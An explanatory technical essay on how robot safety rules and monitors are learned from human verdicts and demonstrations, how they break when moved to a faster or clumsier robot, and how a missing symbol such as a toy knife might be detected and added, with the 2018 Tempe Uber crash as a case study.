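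This definition covers only the danger of a moving robot hitting someone. When the robot stands still, the formula gives 0.16 metres. The person who trained the automaton may have wanted more space than that around a robot holding out a carving knife, so the engineer would have to add a margin for the blade. The ISO standard is also written for industrial workplaces where public access is restricted and the people near the robot are working adults, so it doesn't specify a distance for toddlers.

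### The case for learning from raw states

One argument for dropping fixed symbols is that the problem comes from reducing the situation to one distance, when the robot's raw state also includes its speed and direction. If people mark which states are unsafe, a program can learn that one metre is fine at low speed and too close at high speed, without anyone having to choose a threshold or define "near". It can also learn dangers that its designers never named.

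Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show how little feedback this can take:

1. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The program saves the state at that moment as an *error state*.
2. For each of the N error states, the program calculates the distance to the nearest other error state.
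3. It sorts these distances and uses the k-th smallest as a radius r. The formula for k is the one in Kapoor and colleagues' conformal calibration, with N error states and ε as the miss rate the user will accept.
4. When the robot runs, the program gives a warning whenever the current state is within r of an error state.

If the robot's policy and conditions stay the same, the program misses, on average, at most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. This holds for any measure of distance between states, although a poor measure causes more false alarms. With 25 error states, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. A refined version reduces false alarms by comparing the distance to the nearest error state with the distance to the nearest safe state.

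In the main experiment, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights of a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and stopped 52 of them because the drone had flown too low over a table or tried to go under it, flown through a ladder instead of around it, or come too close to a gate. The program learned an unsafe region in nine dimensions (position, orientation and velocity). Whenever the drone's plan entered that region, a backup controller steered it towards an earlier safe flight.

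Feldman and colleagues then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The drone flew higher over the table, no longer got stuck near the gate and went around the ladder. Its warning score mostly stayed below the limit, and they attribute the few exceptions to differences between the simulation and the real drone. This is good evidence that a rule learned from about an hour of watching can still work after a small change in how the robot moves.

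Symbols such as "under the table" and "through the ladder" would have been hard to think of in advance. The method also works on camera images. In another simulation, the researcher stopped 45 of 200 flights because the drone seemed likely to miss a gate. The program compressed each image to a list of 400 numbers, called a *latent* state, and compared those lists instead of positions. On average, it achieved the guaranteed miss rate.

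### When the policy or the conditions change

The guarantee covers the errors of one particular policy. In a simulation with four pillars that were missing from the drone planner's map, 52% of flights ended in a collision. When Feldman and colleagues made the planner avoid the learned region at all times, 32% of flights still crashed, now mostly at the corners of the pillars. The learned region covered the places where the old policy tended to crash, and a policy that avoided those places made different mistakes. With the backup controller, the collision rate fell to 14%.

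A change in the robot or its surroundings can also shift where errors happen. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and the new distribution of error states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The share of new errors that the region covers is then at least

1 − ε − (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²).

This bound falls quickly as the distance d grows. With 25 error states and ε = 0.05, a distance of d = 0.3 lowers the guaranteed share from 95% to 46%. The true share may be higher, as it was in some experiments. When the recorded errors included collisions with both the upper and the lower pillars, the miss rate stayed close to 5% however often the drone met each kind. When the recorded errors included only the lower pillars, the miss rate rose sharply as more flights started on the upper side.

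The method also evaluates each state separately, so it can learn the knife rule only if the state includes whether a knife is out. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, had already handled rules that depend on the past by training a recurrent network on whole histories of states and actions. At each step, the network estimates the probability that the behaviour is still safe, and the product of these estimates is the probability that the whole run is safe. The network's internal memory serves the same purpose as the automaton's state, and the agent can use it to choose actions.

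Low and Kumar's rules included limits on average speed over the last 50 steps and on how much of the last 20 steps an agent could spend outside a safe zone. The network classified 97–99% of runs correctly, but it learned from about 400,000 runs per task, labelled by a script. A person who judged one run every ten seconds would need more than 1,100 hours to label that many. They didn't look for the smallest number of labels that would work, and they didn't try the network on another robot. When the right symbols are available, an automaton that keeps track of past steps can be learned from far fewer labelled runs. Roy and Huang's learner needed about 16 labelled traces.

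### Learning a constraint without unsafe examples

A learner can also infer what is forbidden by watching someone who never does it, an approach called *inverse constraint learning*. If a driver detours around a patch of ground when a straight line would be quicker, the patch is probably off limits.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe a method that needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward. From the demonstrations, the program learns a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward than the expert's, the program assumes that the expert had a reason not to do it, and trains a neural network to mark those states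 as forbidden. (Another part of the training uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal path with constraints must satisfy.)

Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is valid under ideal assumptions. They assume that the expert's path is the best permitted one, and that the program knows exactly how the robot moves and how much reward it could still earn legally from every state. If a better short stretch broke no rule, the expert could have taken it and then continued legally, which would have made a better permitted path. But the expert's path is already the best one, so the altered stretch must break the rule somewhere.

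In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the regions the method marked as forbidden and the true ones averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had data from policies that might break the rules. On five simulated walking and running robots, agents trained with the new method's constraints broke the true rule 35% to 97% less often than agents trained with the earlier method's. One four-legged robot broke the rule on an average of 2.8 steps out of 1,000, compared with 87.5 under the earlier method.

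In a related experiment that is closer to the problem of re-grounding a symbol, Zhang and colleagues assumed that they knew the form of the constraint, such as "stay on this side of a wall", and estimated only the wall's position, from one demonstration. For two of the robots, the wall was at −3, and the estimates were −2.98 and −2.05. An engineer might similarly estimate the limit for *near* from a demonstration by somebody who keeps the right distance, but the −2.05 estimate shows that a single demonstration can be misleading.

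### Backward reachable tubes

A constraint learned from safe demonstrations implicitly depends on the robot that gave them. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) distinguish two sets of states in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. The *failure set* contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains these states and all others from which nothing the robot does can guarantee that it avoids failure under the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. A car one metre from the tree and heading for it at 100 km/h is in the tube, even though it hasn't hit anything.

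The two separation distances mark the edges of two such tubes. Suppose failure means that the robot touches the person while it is still moving, the person's walking is the disturbance, and the robot can only brake. At 0.5 m/s, the first robot's tube then includes every distance below 0.58 metres. For a second robot that brakes half as hard, the edge at the same speed is at 0.95 metres. A person 0.8 metres away at that speed is outside the first robot's tube but inside the second's, so no constraint based only on distance and speed can mark the edge correctly for both robots.

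Safe demonstrations can't show whether the demonstrator was avoiding the failure set or the tube. A driver who never hits the tree must also stay out of every state that makes hitting it inevitable, so both intentions lead to the same behaviour. Qadri and colleagues prove this, and also that an idealised form of inverse constraint learning recovers exactly the tube. This method compares the states that an unrestricted agent visits with those that the expert visits. The unrestricted agent reaches every state with some probability. The expert reaches every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the states that only the unrestricted agent visits make up the tube. The proof assumes a perfect classifier and an expert who behaves randomly enough to cover everything outside the tube.

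Their experiment used two simulated cars and a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction by about twice as much as the other. Each learning run used about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The constraint learned from the agile car closely matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the clumsy car was larger and resembled that car's tube, which the researchers had calculated separately. They point out that earlier studies often used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure set are nearly the same, so the difference was easy to miss.

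The maze results of Zhang and colleagues can't show whether their method avoids this problem. They measured overlap for a robot at zero velocity, and a robot standing still next to a wall can stay there, so the tube is practically the same as the wall. Their proof distinguishes the tube from the wall in principle, because it gives an infinitely bad value to any state from which violation is inevitable. But calculating those values requires the constraint that the method is meant to find, so in practice the program estimates them from the expert's rewards.

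Feldman and colleagues' method learns from marked errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The person's judgement can still introduce a tube, because they let the person stop a flight when a collision only looks imminent. The learned region does extend in front of the obstacles. Someone who trains a safety automaton by judging whole runs may also object earlier to a robot that brakes badly.

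### What happens when the constraint moves to another robot

Qadri and colleagues analyse this case mathematically but don't test it experimentally. They consider robots that differ only in how strongly they can steer and change speed, so a clumsier robot always has a larger tube. An agile robot that obeys a constraint from a clumsy one will avoid places where it would have been safe, and some tasks may become impossible. A constraint from an extremely agile robot is nearly the failure set, and a clumsy robot can use it without being too cautious, provided it plans with a correct model of its own movement.

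They also conclude that a constraint from a moderately agile robot would make a clumsy one too cautious. This doesn't seem to follow. From any state outside its own tube, the clumsy robot can stay outside that tube forever. The moderate robot's tube lies inside the clumsy robot's, so by staying outside its own tube the clumsy robot also avoids the smaller one, and the constraint doesn't restrict it any further.

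All of this assumes that the robot plans ahead. A monitor that only checks whether the current state is in the forbidden set can fail in a more dangerous way:

| Constraint learned on | Reused on | Robot that plans with its own dynamics | Monitor that checks only the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| agile robot | clumsy robot | safe, with no unnecessary caution | warns too late |
| clumsy robot | agile robot | safe but too cautious | warns too early |

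The fixed threshold for *near* has the same problem as the monitor. The table suggests that an engineer could instead ground a symbol in the failure itself, such as "the blade touches somebody", and use a shield to compute when the robot must act. Engineers have to recompute the shield for each new robot anyway. If a monitor has no model of the robot, the symbol has to describe the edge of the new robot's tube, which the separation formula calculates.

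Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several different robots and keeping only the states that all of them mark as unsafe. They reason that each tube contains the failure set, so their intersection should be close to it. But if the tubes are nested, the intersection is just the tube of the most agile robot. Mistakes also accumulate, because a state drops out of the intersection if even one constraint wrongly marks it as safe. If five learned constraints each miss 2% of the failure set independently, the intersection misses nearly 10%.

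Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. Feldman and colleagues similarly propose describing obstacles relative to the drone, so that it learns that flying under *any* table is unsafe. They warn that a poor choice of features can erase the difference between safe and unsafe states. Choosing features is like choosing a vocabulary, except that features can be numbers instead of true-or-false statements.

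### The same move for symbols and raw states

Suppose an engineer moves both kinds of rule from the slow robot to the fast one without collecting new data. The automaton with the copied threshold reacts 1.14 metres too late. The region learned from the slow robot's data covers both distance and speed, but all its error states have speeds of 0.5 m/s or less. A state at 1.5 m/s may be far from all of them, in which case the basic version of Feldman and colleagues' method gives no warning. They also tried the opposite policy, warning about any state unlike the recorded safe ones. This caused many false alarms because new starting positions were often far from earlier safe flights.

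If the engineer can spend some effort on the new robot, the symbol is easier to correct in this example, because engineers already have a formula for the danger. With two measurements and a line of arithmetic, the engineer can change 0.58 to 1.72. Nobody has a formula for how low a drone may fly over a dining table before its owner gets nervous, so in that case it makes more sense to collect new verdicts.

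New verdicts may not take long to collect. If each of the 100 simulated flights had lasted 25 seconds, like the real ones, watching them would have taken about 42 minutes. But the method needs a realistic simulator, and the researcher found errors quickly because the original policy was so bad. If only 5% of runs were unsafe, somebody would have to watch about 500 runs to collect 25 errors. Feldman and colleagues also assume that the unsafe region doesn't move, which is true of a table but not of a person.

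Once an engineer looks for a stale threshold, it is easier to find than a fault in a nine-dimensional region or a recurrent network. The threshold is a single number, whereas the region can be drawn only in slices and the network can't be read at all. But the symbol's name can make engineers less likely to look. When a log records *near* as false, the person seems to have been at a safe distance, even if they were 1.2 metres from a robot that needed 1.72 metres to stop.

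The two approaches can be combined. A program could learn the region that counts as *near* from people's judgments of raw states, while the automaton tracks whether a knife is out. The learned part would still need new data for a new robot, but it wouldn't have to learn to track the knife.

A few new human judgements can reveal whether a symbol's old meaning still fits the new robot. Feldman and colleagues describe a test for two people who may disagree about safety, which learns a region from one person's error states and checks how many of the other's it covers. An engineer could do the same with two robots by having an observer watch a simulation of the fast robot with a knife out and stop it whenever it gets too close to a person. If the observer stops it ten times, always at distances between 1 and 2 metres, the copied detector will have returned false for *near* every time. To find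 out whether a threshold is too cautious, the engineer would instead look for runs that the observer accepted even though the detector returned true for *near* while the knife was out.

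## Whether a missing symbol can be noticed and added without starting again

Suppose the family in the second kitchen owns a plastic toy knife. The robot picks it up and carries it to a child, and the person who trained the automaton accepts this. The next day the robot does the same with a carving knife, and the person objects. Both runs have the label trace {pick}, {near}, so every automaton over pick, stow and near misclassifies at least one of them.

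Contradictory verdicts like these can show that the vocabulary is missing a symbol, even before anyone knows which one, but they can also have other causes.

### Other causes of contradictory verdicts

People aren't perfectly consistent. If a person gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time and the errors are independent, two recordings that deserve the same verdict will get opposite ones 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). An engineer who shows the person two recordings for each of 16 label traces should therefore expect one or two conflicts even if the vocabulary is complete.

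More recordings of the same trace make the evidence stronger. If the person accepts *a* recordings of a trace and rejects *r*, any automaton misjudges at least min(*a*, *r*) of them, and adding these minimums over all traces gives a lower limit on its total errors. For example, if the person accepts four recordings of {pick}, {near} and rejects six, the limit for that trace is four. If all ten deserved rejection, someone with a 5% error rate would accept four or more only about once in 1,000 tries, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

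A detector error can produce the same pattern. If the near detector mistakes a coat for a person, the robot can produce {pick}, {near} with a carving knife in an empty room, and the person judging the run will rightly accept it. In the office example of Verginis and colleagues, wrong labels meant that no reward machine fitted the rewards, although the vocabulary was sufficient. An engineer who mistook a detector error for a missing symbol might add one that in effect means "the person is a coat". The contradiction would disappear, but the automaton would contain a correction for a faulty detector that the next robot may not have.

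Two checks help to tell the causes apart:

| Cause | Person judges the same recording again | Engineer checks the labels by hand |
|---|---|---|
| careless verdict | the verdict often changes | labels are right |
| change of standards | the verdict changes and then stays the same | labels are right |
| detector error | same verdict | at least one label is wrong |
| missing symbol | same verdict | labels are right |

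*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) deals with conflicts caused by noise or by a system that changes over time, which ordinary learning algorithms can't recover from. Its framework works with any existing learner and is built around a tree of all the observations so far. In more than 18,000 test scenarios, it handled noise and changes better. A missing symbol needs a different solution, because the conflict remains however many times the person answers.

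### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A robot can also detect that something is missing without seeing the same label trace twice. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for robots that learn numerical costs instead of automata. The cost of a trajectory x is θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists its features and θ contains their weights. The robot assumes that a person demonstrates x with probability proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ(x)). If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably they choose a low-cost trajectory.

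Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ and call it *situational confidence*. Suppose there are only two possible trajectories, and the cost of one is 2 higher than the other's under every set of weights the robot considers. The probability that the person chooses the higher-cost one three times in a row is 0.17% if β is 1 and 12.5% if β is 0. If the person does choose it three times, a β of 0 fits about 74 times better, which suggests that the robot's features don't capture what the person cares about.

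In one illustration, a robot arm moves a cup to a table. The robot represents three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table gave the correct weights with a high β, and a real person's demonstration of the same behaviour gave them with a moderately high β. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which none of the three features measured. The estimate then spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The missing feature was close to the knife robot's symbol *near*.

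Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification, or ignore a correction it can't explain. Ignoring the correction might be reasonable when it concerns a preference. When it concerns a safety rule, asking is better, because the correction may be the only evidence of the danger.

They also warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's input. This is more likely when the robot considers many hypotheses, since one of them will often fit a single correction fairly well by chance. The method also doesn't identify the missing feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on the same approach, reports that robots learned fewer unintended lessons when they discounted corrections they couldn't explain. It adds that a robot should ideally identify the missing features too, but that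 a single correction provides very little data compared with the number of features that could be missing.

### Splitting a symbol automatically

*Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) presents a method for learning automata from software in which the learner also repairs the vocabulary. It refines the mapper during learning, so nobody has to do it by hand.

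For each abstract symbol, the learner keeps one concrete input as its representative and uses only representatives in its queries. Contradictions therefore appear only when it receives a counterexample containing other inputs. The learner then replaces these inputs with their representatives, one at a time from left to right, and runs the system after each replacement. If the output changes, the system must distinguish the last input replaced from its representative, so the learner splits the symbol they share in two.

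In one example, a program receives numbered messages and accepts even and odd ones alternately, starting with an even one. The learner initially treats all messages as one symbol, *msg*, and uses message 0 to represent them. The counterexample is message 72, a command to pass it on, then message 73. The program accepts both messages. Replacing 72 with 0 changes nothing, but when the learner also replaces 73 with 0, the program ignores the second message. The learner therefore splits *msg* into two symbols, which turn out to be even and odd messages. It keeps its earlier observations, and its model grows from three states and two symbols to four states and three symbols.

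Howar and colleagues prove that if someone supplies a counterexample whenever the automaton is wrong, the method makes no unnecessary distinctions. If the method finishes, it ends with the coarsest refinement of the original alphabet that removes all contradictions. Each counterexample adds either a state or a symbol, so the number of rounds is at most the final number of states and symbols combined. In a test on a biometric passport, the method started from a very coarse abstraction and reached the same result as researchers who had refined theirs by hand.

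In the kitchen, the representative of {pick} might be a video of the robot picking up a carving knife. The counterexample is the robot picking up a toy knife, followed by {near}, which the person accepts. When the carving knife replaces the toy, the person rejects the sequence, so the learner splits {pick}.

But the learner still can't recognise a toy in a camera image. To classify another knife, the learner has to ask whether it would be acceptable, in the same situation, for the robot to pick up that knife and approach somebody. The answers could be used to train a detector, but a monitor can't ask this every time the robot opens a drawer.

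The method also relies on the system always giving the same output for the same inputs. A person's occasional mistakes would cause it to split symbols needlessly, so an engineer should repeat the question that led to a split before accepting it.

Isberner, Howar and Steffen explain in *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* that an alphabet must be small enough to learn with in reasonable time, yet expressive enough to make the system's behaviour deterministic. They combine automatic refinement with alphabets that can differ from state to state.

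### Adding a fourth proposition to the knife automaton

Adding a fourth proposition to the knife automaton doubles its labels from 8 to 16, and the transitions from its two non-violation states from 16 to 32. The engineer can reuse the original 16 transitions for the labels in which the new proposition is false, but has to decide the other 16.

Inheriting the old verdicts is valid only if the new proposition was false throughout the original training. If the first kitchen had no toy knives, *toy* meets this condition. If it had both real and toy knives, the old verdicts mix the two cases, and the engineer needs the original videos to work out which recordings contained a toy, because the label traces don't include this information. An engineer who expects to extend the vocabulary later should therefore keep the raw recordings along with the verdicts.

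Let *toy* be true if the robot picks up or puts away a knife in this step and every knife it handles in the step is a toy. The proposition can't be true in a step without pick or stow, which rules out 4 of the 16 new transitions. For the other 12, the engineer can tell the automaton to ignore pick and stow whenever toy is true. Only five of them then differ from the old table:

| Current state | Old label | Next state without toy | Next state with toy |
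|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | {pick} | q1 | q0 |
| q0 | {pick, stow} | q1 | q0 |
| q0 | {pick, near} | violation | q0 |
| q0 | {pick, stow, near} | violation | q0 |
| q1 | {stow} | q0 | q1 |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the robot puts away a toy while it has a carving knife out, the knife is still out. An engineer who changed only the pick transitions would remove the false alarms but let the automaton return to q0 too early.

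If nobody can state the exception in a sentence, the engineer can ask about each transition separately. The person judges a run that ends with the new label. If they reject it, the transition leads to the violation state. If they accept it, the engineer adds {near} and asks again, which distinguishes q1 from q0. This takes at most 24 questions for the 12 transitions, more than the 16 or so traces from which Roy and Huang's learner found entire rules. Extending the table may therefore save fewer questions than it seems to. Its main advantage is that the old half stays the same, so nobody has to check it again.

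### When the automaton needs another state

The toy knife requires no extra memory, because the automaton can ignore it. Now suppose the robot can cover a blade, and the person doesn't mind a covered knife near people. If a detector reports at every step whether the knife in the gripper is covered, the existing states are still enough. In q1, the label {near, covered} leads back to q1 instead of the violation state.

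But if the software reports a proposition *cover* only at the moment when the robot puts the cover on or takes it off, the automaton needs a new state, q2, for "knife out and covered". After {pick}, the label {near} is a violation, but after {pick}, {cover} it isn't, so these two histories can't lead to the same state. The covered knife can't share q0 with "knife away" either, because another {cover} would expose the blade. With q2, the automaton has 48 transitions from non-violation states, of which the engineer still inherits 16 and must decide 32.

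In general, the automaton needs a new state if two histories lead to the same old state but some continuation should get different verdicts depending on which history came before it. An engineer who adds the proposition but not q2 has to choose between false alarms for covered knives and missed violations after the cover comes off.

A rule about hot oil is easier to add than either of these exceptions. Let *hot* be true while the robot carries something hot. The rule "never hot and near together" can be a separate automaton that runs alongside the original, leaving the knife table unchanged. An alarm is raised if either automaton detects a violation. This works for new prohibitions but not for exceptions, because a second automaton can reject more runs but cannot accept one that the knife automaton rejects.

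Each new symbol also needs a detector. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) train detectors using labels for whether an image satisfies a whole rule. An expert writes the rule and names its predicates. A pretrained model finds the objects in the image, and a small network learns whether each predicate applies to them. This could reduce the work of labelling examples once an engineer has named a symbol such as *toy*, but the system doesn't propose symbols itself.

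### AutoSpec revises rules with existing predicates

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises safety rules for agents controlled by large language models. It was tested on agents that run Python code and on simulated household robots. People label each run safe or unsafe, and the program looks for runs that the current rules get wrong. A logic solver then finds a small set of predicates that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. The program uses these predicates to add conditions, exceptions or alternative branches to the rules, or it removes a condition that is too strict. It keeps the best revision and repeats.

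In one worked example, a rule flags every network call, including those in nine safe runs where a package manager uses the network. The program adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that sends out credentials by another route, so the program adds a branch for reading credentials and contacting an external host.

The table shows F1 scores. For the last column, the program learned its rules from 70% of the tasks, and Ma and colleagues tested those rules on the other 30%.

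| Type of agent | Experts' original rules | After revision | Revised rules on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.698 | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| Household robot | 0.493 | 0.933 | 0.842 |

The household score of 0.933 probably includes runs that the program used for its revisions, because the reported errors correspond to all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset and the same score is reported for the training runs. The held-out scores are therefore a better guide to new tasks. On the held-out household tasks, the rules caught 89% of the unsafe runs.

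*AutoSpec* selects from existing predicates and doesn't create new ones. Each of the two domains has a library of 16 to 24 predicates, and each predicate is a program function. If the library has no function for recognising a toy knife, no revision can refer to one.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors show where a new predicate would help. Some of these errors may instead come from an incomplete search, since the household test stopped at its five-round limit while the score was still rising. An engineer can check this by comparing the misclassified runs with correctly classified ones. If two runs have the same predicate values at every event but opposite labels, no rule using those predicates can separate them. If the values differ somewhere, a longer search or a more expressive rule might work.

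The rules also evaluate one event at a time, so they have no equivalent of q1. Ma and colleagues note that a predicate can include information about earlier events, and they leave rules with temporal operators to future work. Somebody would have to supply a predicate such as "a knife is out" to express the knife rule in this system.

### Inventing new predicates

Some recent robotics research does create new predicates. In Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, a robot has skills such as stacking objects but starts with no predicates at all. It tries the skills, often choosing sequences that should include both successes and failures, and records images before and after each attempt. The system proposes a new predicate in two situations:

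- A skill succeeds once and fails once, although the current model predicts success both times.
- A success and a failure appear to change the world in the same way, according to the current predicates.

These are contradictions like the one between the toy and the carving knife, except that they involve success and failure instead of a person's verdicts. A large pretrained model compares the two attempts and generates a predicate that would distinguish them. The same model then classifies the predicate as true or false in each state from images. The system keeps the predicate only if it explains enough of all the attempts so far, which guards against accidental differences between the original two. Yang and colleagues report that robots used the resulting predicates to combine their skills in new, longer tasks, in simulation and in the real world.

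*SkillWrapper* would probably not invent *toy* for the kitchen robot, because picking up a toy knife succeeds or fails for much the same reasons as picking up a real one. The selection step in *ExoPredicator* (2025) has a similar bias. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes predicates from demonstrations, and the system keeps those that help a planner use less computation to find plans similar to the successful demonstrations. It could therefore discard a predicate that is essential for safety but useless for planning.

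An engineer could adapt *SkillWrapper*'s approach by giving the model two recordings with the same label trace and opposite human verdicts. The recordings may differ in many ways besides the knife, such as the lighting or the person's clothes. An irrelevant feature that is present at random in half of all recordings matches ten verdicts with probability 1/2¹⁰, so with 100 such features, the expected number that match all ten is about 0.1. But some irrelevant features may not be random. If the robot carries the toy only to children and the carving knife only to adults, "a child is nearby" fits the verdicts as well as "the knife is a toy", and would be dangerous to learn. To tell these apart, the engineer needs a recording of an adult with the toy, and a staged one of a child-sized mannequin with a blunt carving knife.

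The person who gave the verdicts may also be able to name the difference between the two recordings. *InterPreT* (2024), cited in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), learns predicates for planning from language feedback. With the knife robot, the contradiction would determine when to ask the person, and the recordings would allow a specific question about why one is acceptable and the other is not.

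### The 2018 crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a driving system that was missing a category. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The vehicle's software classified objects and predicted their paths from their typical goals and previous movements. It did not use an automaton learned from human feedback.

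The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this software couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's movements, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to allow for false alarms or for the operator to take over.

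The missing goal resembles a missing symbol, but discarding the tracking history is a failure of memory. The knife automaton would have the same problem if it returned to q0 whenever the software reclassified the object in the gripper. Adding a symbol for pedestrians outside crosswalks might not have been enough in Tempe, because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking at her phone when she was supposed to be monitoring the road. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators contributed.

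People at Uber already knew about the danger. The company's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such situations. After the crash, Uber changed its existing software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere and keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber resumed testing in December 2018.

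### Hazards that nobody has judged

A contradiction can appear only after someone has judged the relevant behaviour. If 1% of the robot's runs involve hot oil and a person judges 100 runs chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them involves oil. The verdicts may then all agree with an automaton that has no symbol for hot oil.

A missing symbol can go unnoticed even when the person has judged runs that contain the hazard. Suppose the robot approaches people with hot oil only when it also has a knife out. The person rejects all of these runs, and the knife automaton correctly rejects them too. A contradiction appears only when the person rejects a run in which the robot carries hot oil to someone while all its knives are in the drawer, and has also accepted a harmless run with the same label trace.

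An engineer is more likely to notice a missing symbol after collecting recordings of the same label trace with different tools, people and rooms, and asking for a verdict on each. Learners that choose only new label traces, like Roy and Huang's, do not make these comparisons. The engineer will still miss a relevant object, such as a pan of oil, unless someone thinks to include it or the robot carries it while a person is watching.
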